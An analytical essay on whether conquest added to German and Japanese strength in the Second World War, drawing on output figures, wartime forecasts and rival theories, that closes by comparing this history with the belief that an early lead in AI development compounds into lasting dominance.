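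These ratios assume that every territory produced as much in wartime as in peacetime. Harrison also estimates what the great powers actually produced each year. The table uses his figures for 1941 and adds countries in the order they entered the war.

| Countries counted | Allied output (billion dollars) | Axis output (billion dollars) | Allied output ÷ Axis output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain against Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France | 344 | 715 | 0.5 |
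| The same, plus the Soviet Union (June 1941) | 703 | 715 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus the United States and Japan (December 1941) | 1,797 | 911 | 2.0 |

(Adding the British Empire to one side and the smaller countries Germany had conquered to the other would raise the 0.5 to about 0.75.)

After the fall of France, Britain faced opponents with twice its output, but eighteen months later the Allies had twice the output of the Axis. Harrison counts the Soviet Union and the United States as Allies throughout, which puts the ratio of Allied to Axis output at 2.4 in 1938, 2.1 in 1940 and 2.0 in 1941. The conquests had therefore reduced this ratio by only about a sixth. It then rose to 2.1 in 1942, 2.3 in 1943 and 3.1 in 1944.

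Harrison thinks Axis leaders expected to take over rich territories intact and did not expect their enemies to become much richer. Instead, French output under German control fell from 130 billion dollars in 1941 to 93 billion in 1944. American output rose from 943 billion in 1940 to 1,499 billion in 1944, an increase of 556 billion, which was more than Germany's output in any year of the war. Liberman's rule of thumb is that a vassal is worth half as much as a committed ally. By that rule, the 800 billion that the Axis added between 1938 and 1942 was worth about 400 billion, less than American growth alone.

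Germany had an economic advantage on the eastern front. Soviet output fell from 417 billion dollars in 1940 to 274 billion in 1942, about two-thirds of Germany's. The Soviet land Germany occupied had produced more than a third of prewar Soviet output. Germany got little from this land, but the Soviet Union couldn't use it either, so these conquests were less of a burden to Germany than their yields suggest. The Soviet Union survived partly by moving 44 per cent of its output from civilian to military use in two years.

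### What American leaders feared

American leaders feared that conquest would give Germany the power its leaders hoped for. Roosevelt (1940), in *Radio Address Delivered by President Roosevelt From Washington, December 29, 1940*, told the public that the Nazis meant to enslave Europe and use its resources "to dominate the rest of the world". If Britain fell, he said, the Axis would control four continents and the high seas, and the United States would have to permanently become a military power with a war economy, even if nobody invaded it.

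Roosevelt was trying to win support for arming Britain, so the speech is weak evidence of what he privately believed. A secret paper from September 1941 is better evidence of official thinking. The Joint Board (1941), the joint planning body of the American army and navy, suggested in it that a Germany that had conquered Europe might offer the United States several years of peace "for the purpose of organizing her gains". Germany would rebuild its economy, enlarge its forces, set up friendly governments in South America, and eventually attack. The Board admitted that this was not certain. It expected Japan to want a similar pause after conquering Southeast Asia, and it wanted the United States to restore balances of power in Europe and Asia.

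The same paper weakens its own warning by pointing out that German strength shrank with distance. In eastern Russia or West Africa, Germany could use only a fraction of the force that had beaten France, and Brazil would have been harder still. The Board's answer was presumably that Germany could overcome this if left undisturbed for several years. Historians still disagree about how real the danger was. Rauchway (2023), in *The German threat to the United States, 1940–1941*, quotes a critic who thought Roosevelt's military scenarios "had little basis in reality". Van Evera accepts that captured industry was valuable to Germany, but treats it as a separate question whether a ruler of all Europe and Asia could have drawn enough strength from such industry to threaten the United States.

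Whether or not the fear was justified, it affected whom the United States chose to help. The Joint Board wanted to keep Britain in the war because operations against Germany depended on it. The board also wanted to arm the Soviet Union, because no other opponent of Germany had enough soldiers near the centre of German power, and it wanted Chinese attacks to wear down the Japanese army. Germany came first in these plans. According to the US Army's history in *The Axis Threat*, Roosevelt and his advisers always considered Germany the greatest threat, and Japan a real but smaller one.

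### Rearmament and Lend-Lease

The United States began to arm seriously only after France fell. In July 1940 Congress approved a programme to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent, and in September it introduced the country's first peacetime conscription. Price Fishback, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, reports that defence spending rose from under 2 per cent of national output in 1940 to 5.1 per cent in 1941 and over 37 per cent in 1945.

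Germany's conquest of France had prompted the United States to rearm, so Nagano wanted to fight before American rearmament went much further. The conquest therefore helped to bring the United States into the war through Japan. Neither Berlin nor Tokyo seems to have planned this.

The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 allowed the president to supply weapons, food and raw materials, without immediate payment, to countries whose defence he considered vital to the United States. Roosevelt extended the scheme to China that spring and to the Soviet Union in the autumn. David Edgerton, also in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, argues that it helped Britain before many goods had arrived, because Britain could move workers and buildings into war production from the export trades it had relied on to earn dollars. By 1944 American supplies added more than 15 per cent to Britain's own output. Over the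 war, Britain and the Soviet Union received about 50 billion dollars' worth of aid.

The Allied lead in output took time to become a lead in weapons. *Conversion*, an American wartime publication, put Axis war production at about 45 billion dollars, roughly as much as Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States produced together. The Axis countries had started earlier. Germany was already devoting nearly a quarter of its output to war in 1939.

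In early 1942 the American government's *Report to the Nation* set goals of 60,000 aircraft and 45,000 tanks for that year and 125,000 aircraft and 75,000 tanks for the next. By Fishback's count the United States built nearly 300,000 aircraft in the whole war but only a little over 80,000 tanks, far fewer than the 120,000 set as the goal for 1942 and 1943 alone. Even so, Harrison finds that between 1942 and 1944 the Allies made about two and a half times as many combat aircraft as the Axis and five times as many tanks.

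### Scorched earth, blockade and bombing

The Allies also reduced what the Axis could get from its conquests. Retreating Soviet troops and Dutch engineers wrecked mines and oil wells, and the Soviet Union moved munitions factories out of the German army's path. Defenders lose little by destroying mines and wells that the invader would otherwise capture.

The naval blockade limited Germany and Italy to trading with neutral countries they could reach overland, such as Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey. Harrison estimated that the neutral countries within reach of the European Axis had a combined prewar output of 151 billion dollars, compared with 259 billion for those open to the Allies, mostly in Latin America. In 1941 the Joint Board thought blockade was likely to be the most effective way to attack Germany and Japan for the time being, but it did not expect ships and aircraft to win the war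 without armies.

Bombing factories often achieved little. From August to October 1943, American bombers attacked the plants around Schweinfurt that made about half of Germany's ball bearings. They destroyed most of the plants and suffered heavy losses, but German war production hardly changed. Harrison, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, cites this as an example of Olson's point about substitutes. Many German machines used ball bearings where plain ones would do, so engineers could save the remaining ball bearings for machines that needed them. Germany also rebuilt the lost capacity at scattered sites.

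Attacks on fuel worked much better. Germany lost access to Romania's oil in August 1944, and repeated bombing that summer pushed its synthetic fuel output below consumption. When the German army attacked in the Ardennes in December, its plans relied on capturing Allied fuel. The synthetic fuel plants had protected Germany from the blockade for several years, but Allied bombers could attack them, and Germany had no further substitute for the fuel they made.

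### O'Brien's argument about air and sea power

The historian Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War was Won* that Allied air and sea power decided the war by destroying more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield. His total includes equipment that was never built, because Japan could not ship bauxite for its aircraft, Germany could not move coal and parts by rail, and bombing stopped production in factories. More was lost on the way to the front. Fuel shortages had cut pilots' training, and they crashed new aircraft that hurried factories had built with hidden faults. At times Japan lost twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

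O'Brien supports this with figures on each country's arms production. In July 1944, when German arms production peaked, aircraft made up 48 per cent of it and tanks less than 8 per cent. Harrison (2015), in *World War II*, a review of the book, puts the share of air and naval weapons at about 65 per cent in Germany and Britain, 74 per cent in the United States and 83 per cent in Japan, but only 33 per cent in the Soviet Union. O'Brien concludes that the great land battles, such as Stalingrad and Kursk, destroyed too little equipment to be decisive.

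If he is right, estimates of what Germany extracted from occupied Europe overstate what conquest added to its fighting power. French money might pay for an aircraft that crashed on its way to an airfield. Aircraft that Germany paid for itself crashed too, so these losses reduced the total that reached the front without changing the share that conquest contributed.

Harrison, who had earlier written that Stalingrad was decisive, accepts much of this but thinks O'Brien undervalues soldiers and territory. Germany could replace the 2,000 tanks it lost at Stalingrad, but it could not easily replace 800,000 men. Aircraft need airfields, and factories need land that an enemy cannot overrun. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the war in the air and at sea would have become much harder for Britain and the United States. Harrison concludes that no single theatre decided the war.

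The timing of Germany's defeats supports Harrison's objection. The Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941 and defeated them at Stalingrad the following winter, before bombing had done most of its damage. O'Brien's figures better explain why Germany and Japan could not recover after 1943 than why their advances had stopped by then.

### Was a hostile coalition bound to form?

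Van Evera thinks conquest provokes opposing coalitions more readily now than in the ancient world, because modern communications allow governments to coordinate. Rome's victims failed to combine against it. The 1930s fit this explanation poorly. Britain, France and the Soviet Union had telegraphs and telephones but still failed to form an alliance against Germany in 1939. Stalin instead made a pact with Hitler and kept sending him raw materials until the day Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Japan held Manchuria for ten years without facing a coalition.

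An earlier response to Germany might have required fewer resources. Ferguson (2006), in *The Second World War as an Economic Disaster*, argues that the economic case for appeasing Germany was unsound and that the Western powers could have deterred it. Harrison's figures partly support this, since Britain and France together produced about a quarter more than Germany and Austria in 1938. But Britain and France would have been weaker than Germany, Italy and Japan combined, and British governments had to consider all three.

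Ferguson also thinks the Axis never had a realistic chance of winning. This fits Japan better than Germany. US output in 1941 was nearly three times the combined earlier output of Japan, its colonies and the Southeast Asian territories it was about to seize, even with the captured lands' output counted in full. Better convoys and fewer mistakes could have delayed Japan's defeat, but Japan had no means of forcing the United States to give up. Japan could have kept much more of its empire by stopping before it moved into Indochina, because the United States was still selling it oil until then.

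Germany came much closer to victory. After June 1940 it dominated the continent west of the Soviet Union, and Britain could not dislodge it. British observers were less gloomy than one might expect. Geoffrey Crworther, the editor of *The Economist*, put the income of Britain and its dominions at 40 units against 55 for Nazi Europe, and thought Britain's higher income per person would leave it more to spend on weapons. But the Joint Board concluded in September 1941 that Germany's existing European enemies, including the Soviet Union, could not defeat it without American forces. Harrison thinks economics settled the final outcome, but he attributes the end of the Axis advance largely to military failures rather than economic weakness.

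Hitler might therefore have kept western Europe for years if he had not attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941 or declared war on the United States that December. Even then, American help for Britain would probably have kept growing. Lend-Lease was already law, and the Joint Board wanted the United States to enter the war. Nobody can know whether Congress would have declared war without an attack on the United States. In December 1940 Roosevelt had said he had no intention of sending an army to Europe.

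Hitler's declaration of war on the United States looks like a mistake that he could have avoided without giving up his main aims. Calling off the invasion of the Soviet Union, however, would have meant giving up his main aim, which had always been to take Soviet land. If Germany had stopped in 1940, it would have kept the factories of France and Belgium but would have gone on buying Soviet oil and grain.

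## Was belief in the value of conquest the cause of expansion, or a justification for it?

If their leaders valued conquest only for the strength it added, Germany had good reason to stop and keep its gains after the fall of France, as Japan did after seizing Manchuria. Both governments kept expanding, so resources may have been more their justification for expansion than their motive.

### The rival explanations

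Van Evera largely accepts the leaders' own explanation, that they expanded because they believed captured resources would make them safer and stronger. A second explanation is that racial ideology was the main motive. Hitler wanted to settle Germans on land in the east and to destroy Bolshevism and Europe's Jews, and he might have wanted that land even if Germany had had plenty of grain.

The political scientist Jack Snyder gives a third explanation in *Myths of Empire* (1991). Expansion brings large benefits to a few groups, such as armies, navies and arms makers, while everyone shares the burden. Where such groups dominate politics, they agree to support one another's projects, and the country expands more than any one group wanted. They cannot tell the public that they want contracts or promotions, so they say that the country needs an empire to be safe. After years of this, some leaders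 come to believe it, an effect Snyder calls "blowback". In his account, the belief starts as a justification and can later become a cause.

Another explanation, for Japan only, is that the army and navy were competing for money and steel. To justify their claims, the army needed the Soviet Union as its main enemy and the navy needed the United States. Leaders may also have fought because they expected their chances of winning to get worse, whatever they thought the territory was worth. Monteiro and Debs argue in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that a weaker state may fight because a stronger one can hold back its growth.

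| Explanation | What leaders should want most | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in cumulative resources | Land with the food, fuel and industry that war consumes | Secure supplies from elsewhere, or evidence that conquest costs too much |
| Racial ideology | Land for settlers, even if it yields little | Probably only defeat |
| Coalitions of interest groups | Every group's project at once | A government able to refuse the groups |
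| Army–navy rivalry | Targets that justify each service's budget | One service admitting that it cannot fight its chosen enemy |
| Closing window | Whichever enemy is temporarily weak | A balance of power that stops moving |
| Limits on growth | Resources that the stronger state controls | A promise of access that the stronger state cannot break |

### How a stronger state's power over trade could lead to war

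In Monteiro and Debs's model, a weaker state decides how much to invest in its economy, and a stronger state then bargains with it over the proceeds. The stronger state cannot commit in advance to a generous offer, so it offers only enough to make peace as good as war for the weaker state. The weaker state's share of the proceeds therefore depends on its chance of winning a war, and it invests little when it expects that share to be small.

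Suppose an invented country's output rises with the fifth root of its investment. If it could keep everything, it would invest 20 a year and produce 100, for a gain of 80. If its chance of winning a war is 25 per cent, it invests only about 3.5 and produces 71, for a gain of 67 that the two states divide. Peace therefore wastes about 13 a year. If its chance of winning is 50 per cent, peace wastes only about 4. If war would cost the two sides 8 a year between them, and they care nearly as much about the future as the present, the weaker country may fight because the winner can invest freely from then on. The stronger one has no such reason to fight.

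In Bonfatti and O'Rourke's model, a blockade can make a rising country attack because its chance of winning is falling. Here even a country whose chance of winning is improving may attack. That is useful, because by Monteiro and Debs's figures the German economy grew from 31 per cent of the American one in 1929 to 43 per cent in 1938, and Japan's from 15 per cent in 1929 to 23 per cent in 1940. (Some of this was the American Depression.)

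The theory fits Japan in the summer of 1941 fairly well, since the United States did control Japan's oil. It fits the earlier expansion badly, because American restrictions mostly followed Japanese conquests. American lenders had also supplied Germany with 27 billion marks between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it paid in reparations, and a country trying to hold Germany back would have been unlikely to allow that. Monteiro and Debs apply the theory to Germany mainly to explain why Hitler declared war on the United States in December 1941, and they do not claim that economic motives were the only ones. The model also assumes that the winner can grow freely, but Japan's navy admitted that it had no means of defeating the United States outright.

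### What they chose to conquer

Germany's most profitable conquests were industrial, but Hitler had not wanted them for their industry. He wanted farmland in the east, and German officials at first planned to make France more agricultural. This is evidence against the idea that German leaders considered the most productive territory the most valuable to conquer. It is consistent with their believing that Germany most needed food and fuel that the British navy could not cut off.

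Van Evera tests two explanations for Hitler's decision to go to war, ideology and a temporary military advantage (a "window"), and thinks the window explains more. Hitler's ideology called for a war against the Soviet Union, yet he fought France and Britain first. Britain and France together outspent Germany on arms by about 2 to 1 in 1933, but Germany outspent them by about the same ratio in 1937 and 1938. Hitler knew that this lead would not last, and told his generals in August 1939 that conditions for war were better than they would be in two or three years.

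The test somewhat understates the role of ideology. Van Evera also reports that Hitler thought destroying France made sense only as a means to expansion elsewhere, and that he attacked it in 1940 partly to keep it from striking while he fought in the east. The war in the west therefore served the ideological aim. Windows explain the order and dates of Hitler's attacks much better than they explain his aims. The United States had a large temporary lead over the Soviet Union in the early 1950s and did not attack, so a window seems to lead to war only when a government already wants or expects one.

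Some of Hitler's decisions show that he took resources seriously. In August 1941 he overruled generals who wanted to march on Moscow, and sent forces south towards the coal and industry of the Donets basin. The following summer he tried to seize the Caucasian oilfields. But when the pursuit of labour or food conflicted with the murder of Jews and the starvation of Soviet prisoners, the regime usually put the killing first.

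Japan's choice of Manchuria in 1931 and of the oil-rich Indies in 1941 fits the belief in resources better. In July 1941, just after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, Foreign Minister Matsuoka Yosuke wanted Japan to attack it too. The army had long considered the Soviet Union its main enemy, but Japan's leaders decided to go south. If the army had cared only about justifying its own budget, it would probably have pressed harder for war in the north, although its defeat at Nomonhan had given it another reason for caution. The war in China fits the belief much less well, because most of the country had few of the minerals Japan lacked.

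In August 1936 Japan's leading ministers adopted a policy that combined the army's plans against the Soviet Union with the navy's plans for the south. This is the kind of bargain Snyder describes. A government short of steel and trying to match its aims to its resources would have chosen between the two sets of plans.

When conquered territory yielded less than expected, Germany and Japan changed their methods more than their aims. German officials began to rebuild Ukrainian mines that they had meant to neglect, and Japanese planners raised Manchuria's targets and looked to north China for more ore. This is limited evidence on whether belief in the value of conquest caused expansion, because people who believe in self-sufficiency can always take a shortage as proof that the empire is still too small.

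### Offers of trade and colonies

In March 1938 the British ambassador, Nevile Henderson, offered Germany a part in a new colonial arrangement in central Africa. Hitler replied that the colonial question could wait as long as ten years. Nine days later German troops entered Austria. His lack of interest in African colonies fits his ideology, but it also fits his fear of blockade, because the British navy could have cut one off.

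In April 1939 Roosevelt asked Hitler to promise not to attack some thirty countries, and offered talks on disarmament and freer trade in return. Hitler mocked the message before the Reichstag. Monteiro and Debs point out that the United States could not have bound itself to keep its markets open, but nearly every trade agreement has this problem. Hitler, who had rejected living by trade since 1925, showed no interest in finding out what guarantees he could get.

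Hitler's treatment of Soviet supplies is more revealing. The British navy could not stop them, yet he attacked the country that was sending them. A leader who cared only about secure supplies might have worried that Stalin would cut them off, but he would have had a strong reason to wait, especially while Britain was undefeated.

Japan was more willing to bargain. On 24 July 1941 Roosevelt suggested making Indochina neutral and guaranteeing Japan access to its rice and raw materials. Japanese troops were already moving into the south of the colony, and Japan did not take up the idea. In November it offered to leave southern Indochina in exchange for oil, but still refused to leave China. Japan's leaders wanted oil enough that they were willing to give up a recent gain, but not the war they had been fighting since 1937.

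### What they said in private

A pretext is meant for an audience, so it should appear more often in public than in private. In Germany the reverse was largely true. Hitler made the case for conquest to his commanders and in secret papers, but in public statements of 1933 and 1935, which Van Evera quotes, he professed a heartfelt German desire for peace.

Hitler's unpublished *Zweites Buch* is better evidence of what he believed than the minutes of the November 1937 meeting, because private audiences also need persuading. In the book he repeated his argument about land and food, and added that Germany needed territory on an American scale to avoid the status of Holland or Switzerland. He wrote it for readers, but it agrees so well with what he said before and afterwards that it is hard to doubt he meant it.

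The Japanese government told its people that it was liberating Asia, and after 1937 it forbade newspapers to suggest that its policy was aggressive. But at the private meeting of army officers in March 1928, somebody asked Tojo whether Japan had to take Manchuria for its resources, and according to *Planning for War*, he answered, "Exactly." At the conferences of 1941, Japan's leaders also talked far more about oil, nickel and shipping than about the freedom of other Asians.

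Private papers are an imperfect test of motives, though, because few officers would say in a minuted meeting that they wanted a promotion. In 1935 Colonel Sakai Takashi had pro-Japanese Chinese editors murdered, blamed Chinese extremists, and used the killings to force a neutral zone on north China. The army promoted him to major general. Japan's consul in Tianjin wrote in his diary that officers there wanted promotions like those their colleagues had won in Manchuria. *Planning for War* therefore argues that ambition played a large part in the expansion. But ambition is a better explanation for why officers took the initiative than for why the government backed them.

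### The Japanese forecasts of 1941

If Japan's leaders went to war because they overestimated what conquest would yield, better forecasts might have stopped them, but they already had several. In September 1939, soon after Nomonhan, Colonel Iwakuro Hideo of the Army Ministry told an accounting officer, Akimaru Jiro, to set up a unit to study economic warfare in case Japan had to fight Britain and the United States. Akimaru recruited leading economists, including Arisawa Hiromi, who was on bail after being arrested for left-wing activity. Makino, in *陸軍秋丸機関による経済研究の結論*, quotes Akimaru as saying in December 1939 that Japan, Manchuria and China together could supply themselves and need not fear fighting the whole world.

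His economists were less confident. Around the beginning of 1941, Nakayama Ichiro's group reported that Japan could not fight a war twice the size of the one in China. Colonel Okada Kikusaburo, who ran the Army Ministry's office for estimating war materials, thought that Japan could probably take the south if the war lasted under two years and the Soviet Union stayed out, but he considered a longer war very dangerous. In March he estimated that Japan's material strength would fall to 75–80 per cent in the first year of war and 65–70 per cent in the second.

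The estimates seem to have restrained the army for a while. In June 1941 the army and navy adopted a policy of advancing south without provoking Britain or the United States. Ishii Akiho, a staff officer who worked on it, recalled that everyone wanted to go south by force but understood that Japan could not. This is good evidence that beliefs about resources affected decisions, because a more pessimistic estimate led to a more cautious policy. The policy failed when the move into southern Indochina brought on the oil embargo.

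Akimaru's unit presented its main reports to army leaders in July. According to Makino (2019), in *英米合作経済抗戦力調査*, the economists concluded that Britain could not pay for a war of 4 million men on its own. The United States could cover Britain's shortfall within 12 to 18 months of entering the war, and would still have 7 to 8 billion dollars' worth of war materials left for other allies. The only serious weakness they found was shipping. If the Axis sank more than 500,000 tons of British ships a month, American aid might not get through.

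For this figure, the economists assumed that Britain and the United States could together build about 6 million tons of shipping in 1943. They had added up each country's output in its best year after the First World War, without accounting for welding or prefabrication. The United States alone built 12.5 million tons in 1943, so even these gloomy reports were much too optimistic on the point that mattered most.

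Takemura Tadao was equally blunt in a companion report on Germany. He expected German economic strength to peak in 1941 and then decline, unless Germany beat the Soviet Union in about two months and could use Soviet labour and grain at once. Yet he recommended that Japan fight a "resource war" in the south.

Makino found evidence against Arisawa's postwar claim, believed for decades, that the army had burned the report on Britain and America because it was so unwelcome. Copies survived, the unit's papers of 1942 mention the report as already distributed, and Arisawa himself apparently cited it in 1944. Takemura had even published his figures in magazines. Makino thinks the army had no need to suppress the reports because readers could interpret them however they liked. The economist Akamatsu Kaname heard that the unit had concluded that a war with America would be all right. Endo Takekatsu,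 Akimaru's superior, remembered the scholars bending their conclusions to suit the army's mood. He also thought that the army had made the decision for war elsewhere and used the research only to work out how to fight.

The Total War Research Institute, a government college that opened in 1941, reached a clearer conclusion. Its students were about three dozen officials, officers and businessmen, mostly in their early thirties. That summer they formed a mock cabinet and simulated a war with the United States. They found that Japan would win the early battles, run short of materials as it lost ships, and be losing by the time the Soviet Union joined its enemies. Friar Musings' *The Blind Alley* summarizes their finding as that Japan had no chance of winning.

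The students presented their results to Konoe and Tojo in late August. In the journalist Inose Naoki's 1983 account, Tojo praised their work and didn't dispute their figures, but called it a desk exercise. He said that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either and that unexpected things decide wars, and he told them not to discuss their findings outside.

### Misperception or gamble?

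Other leaders were hardly more hopeful than the students. *リアリズムとリベラリズムの相克* (Saito 2014) reports that the emperor asked Nagano in late July 1941 how Japan could win a long war. Nagano admitted that, although the documents stated that Japan would win, he could not see how. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the fleet, expected to do well for six months or a year but had "utterly no confidence for the second and third years" (HistoryNet). *Japanese Perspective of Total War* (Wada) also finds that army and navy planners had expected a long war.

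Makino's 2018 book on the Akimaru unit therefore treats the decision as a gamble between bad options. Without oil, Japan faced an almost certain decline over the next two or three years. War would probably end worse, but it offered a small chance that Germany would beat Britain and the Soviet Union and that the United States would then settle. The plan for ending the war, which leaders approved on 15 November, relied on this sequence.

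Psychologists have found that people often gamble when every option looks like a loss. For example, many people prefer a 90% chance of losing 40 and a 10% chance of losing nothing to a certain loss of 30, although the gamble loses 36 on average. Kobayashi (2025), in *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, uses prospect theory, which describes this behaviour, to explain the army's choice. Makino also blames Japan's divided command. According to Tsuneki's (2019) summary of the argument, the leaders took a risky option more easily because no one was clearly in charge.

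The navy's behaviour supports this part of the argument. In October 1941 Navy Minister Oikawa Koshiro had grave doubts about war, but he left the decision to Konoe and would not say openly that the navy could not win. The navy had claimed steel and money for years on the grounds that it was preparing to fight the United States. Rivalry between the services gave the people who most doubted the war a reason not to say so, though it may not have made anyone want the war.

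Japan's decision for war was only partly a knowing gamble. Its leaders knew the odds in a long war were poor, and their forecasts of oil from the Indies were fairly accurate at first. But they were wrong about Germany, whose army was stalling outside Moscow as they made their final decision, and about how the United States would respond to an attack. Van Evera points out that they thought the United States was hostile enough to destroy Japan if Japan did nothing, yet mild enough to accept defeat in Asia. They also treated withdrawal from China as a loss no government could bear, which made the remaining options look worse than they were.

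### Mearsheimer's defence and the reply

The political scientist John Mearsheimer defends both countries' reasoning in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He argues that states can never be sure of each other's intentions, so it makes sense for them to gain power when the likely benefits exceed the risks. He accepts Liberman's evidence that conquest can be profitable, and cites a count showing that the countries that started wars won 39 of 63 between 1815 and 1980. In his view, Hitler had learned from the First World War and tried to defeat his enemies one at a time. Many foreign experts also expected the Soviet Union to collapse in 1941. Mearsheimer argues that Japan faced two terrible options and chose the one that gave it some chance of remaining a great power.

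Van Evera answers realists who take this view by arguing that aggressors are punished more often than rewarded, and that other powers usually contain or destroy them. The count of wars does not settle the matter, because it gives a short border war the same weight as a world war, and a state can win a war without profiting from it. Record blames the Axis defeat partly on "strategic incompetence", including territorial aims far beyond the Axis countries' strength.

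Mearsheimer is right that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, and his defence is fairly persuasive for Japan if we consider only the autumn of 1941. But Japan reached that point by choosing to fight on in China and then to enter Indochina, when it still had better options. The defence is weaker for Germany. A calculated risk requires some estimate of how other states will respond, and in 1937 Hitler dismissed his generals' attempt to give him one. In December 1941 he declared war on the United States with the Soviet Union still undefeated, which is hard to reconcile with fighting enemies one at a time.

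### Germany

Hitler sincerely believed that Germany needed more land to feed itself and survive a blockade, and this belief made him more impatient for war, but it was probably not the main cause of the war in the east. He refused to consider trade as a substitute for conquest, attacked the Soviet Union even though Britain could not stop its deliveries to Germany, and planned to get rid of the people whose work made the conquered land productive. A German leader who feared blockade but did not share Hitler's racial ideas might well have rearmed and bullied Germany's smaller neighbours, but it is much harder to imagine him invading the Soviet Union to settle it.

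Snyder's theory explains Hitler's decisions less well, because Hitler did not need to bargain with interest groups over foreign policy. It better explains where his ideas came from and why so few people around him objected. German nationalists had been calling for a larger empire since the 1890s, and by 1937 Hitler's generals were arguing about the risks of taking land without questioning the need for it.

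### Japan

In Japan, the belief in the value of captured resources did more to cause the expansion. The total-war officers wanted Manchuria for its coal and iron, gave that reason in private as well as in public, and had planned before the Depression to take it. Fear of the Soviet army may have decided when they acted and how much they took. Ten years after the seizure of Manchuria, the need for oil largely determined where Japan attacked.

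The belief does not explain why Japan kept fighting in China, where the war was consuming the materials that self-sufficiency required. Ishiwara, who believed in the value of captured resources as firmly as anyone, had seen this in 1937. Ambitious officers, a government that rewarded them, and two services that would not admit weakness better explain why the war continued. By 1941 the deaths had become another reason to continue. Saito quotes Tojo, then army minister, saying that he could not bear to abandon China after losing 200,000 men there.

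## What does this history say about the belief that the first to build powerful AI takes all?

Some people who build and govern artificial intelligence believe that a lead in AI will compound until nobody can catch or resist the leader. This belief goes further than anything German or Japanese leaders claimed for coal or farmland. Japan needed a new campaign to gain each new coalfield, whereas in this view an AI lead would grow without one.

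### How a small lead could grow

AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, partly to build the next models. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, progress will accelerate. On this view, a company or country with a slight lead when this acceleration begins will soon be so far ahead in science, weapons and cyberattacks that nobody can refuse its demands.

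This could happen even if the leader never gets further ahead in time. Suppose a follower does everything the leader does, but six months later. At the old pace, the follower is missing half a year of progress. If the pace quadruples, six months contain as much progress as two years did before, and at sixteen times the old pace, they contain as much as eight years did. The follower, still six months behind, may then be like an air force of 1932 facing one of 1940. Such a gap can decide the outcome only if the leader uses it before the follower catches up or copies the leader's work.

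Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains what could slow this down. What a model can do depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Researchers improve only the methods, and they need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and computing power matter equally to research, so with a fixed supply of chips the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace takes nine times as much work. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Progress therefore keeps accelerating only if each new model adds more research labour than the next improvement uses up. By default, Cotra expects AI to go on speeding researchers up more and more. A simple extrapolation then gives superintelligence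 (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

There is evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck in the coming year. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. The acceleration has not put any developer far ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that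 leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

### Who holds the belief

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a machine far more intelligent than people would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of an advantage to dominate the world completely. He thought the answer depended largely on how fast the machine improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the leading project would probably have no rival at the same stage, but it probably would have one if this took decades.

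Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his advice to the American government on this idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes his view, quotes his warning that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Japan's total-war officers also presented their programme as a matter of survival.

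Amodei was more careful in a January 2025 essay quoted by 404 Media. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. He added that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", but that it was unclear whether a world in which only they had such models would last. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and that their main task was to avoid wasting an advantage they already had.

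In September 2026 President Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that losing the lead would threaten national security. Neither remark mentions compounding. Someone could agree with both because they think AI is useful to armies and companies, as steel was, without expecting the leader to become impossible to catch.

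American officials seem to have spoken in much the same way in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes journalists who reported, after background conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, that every risk was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". This is some evidence that the officials meant what they said in public, but such conversations are only partly private, because officials know that journalists will use them.

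### The doubters

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, thinks the AI race between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one. He argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), quoted in *The three main doctrines*, that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost all the people promoting the stronger versions of the story are in the West. He thinks the real race is between companies that are mostly American. Many of those who warn about China also stand to gain from the investment and looser rules that the warnings help justify.

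Snyder said much the same about the groups that profited from empire. But British arms makers profited from rearmament in the 1930s, and the German threat was still real. A speaker's financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about China matters more. If Chinese leaders don't think they are racing to dominate the world with AI, American haste could lead them to start, much as Japan's preparations for a cut-off helped cause one.

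Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that powerful AI would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that people adopt inventions much more slowly than they make them. A hospital has to test a new system, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange their buildings and work around the motors.

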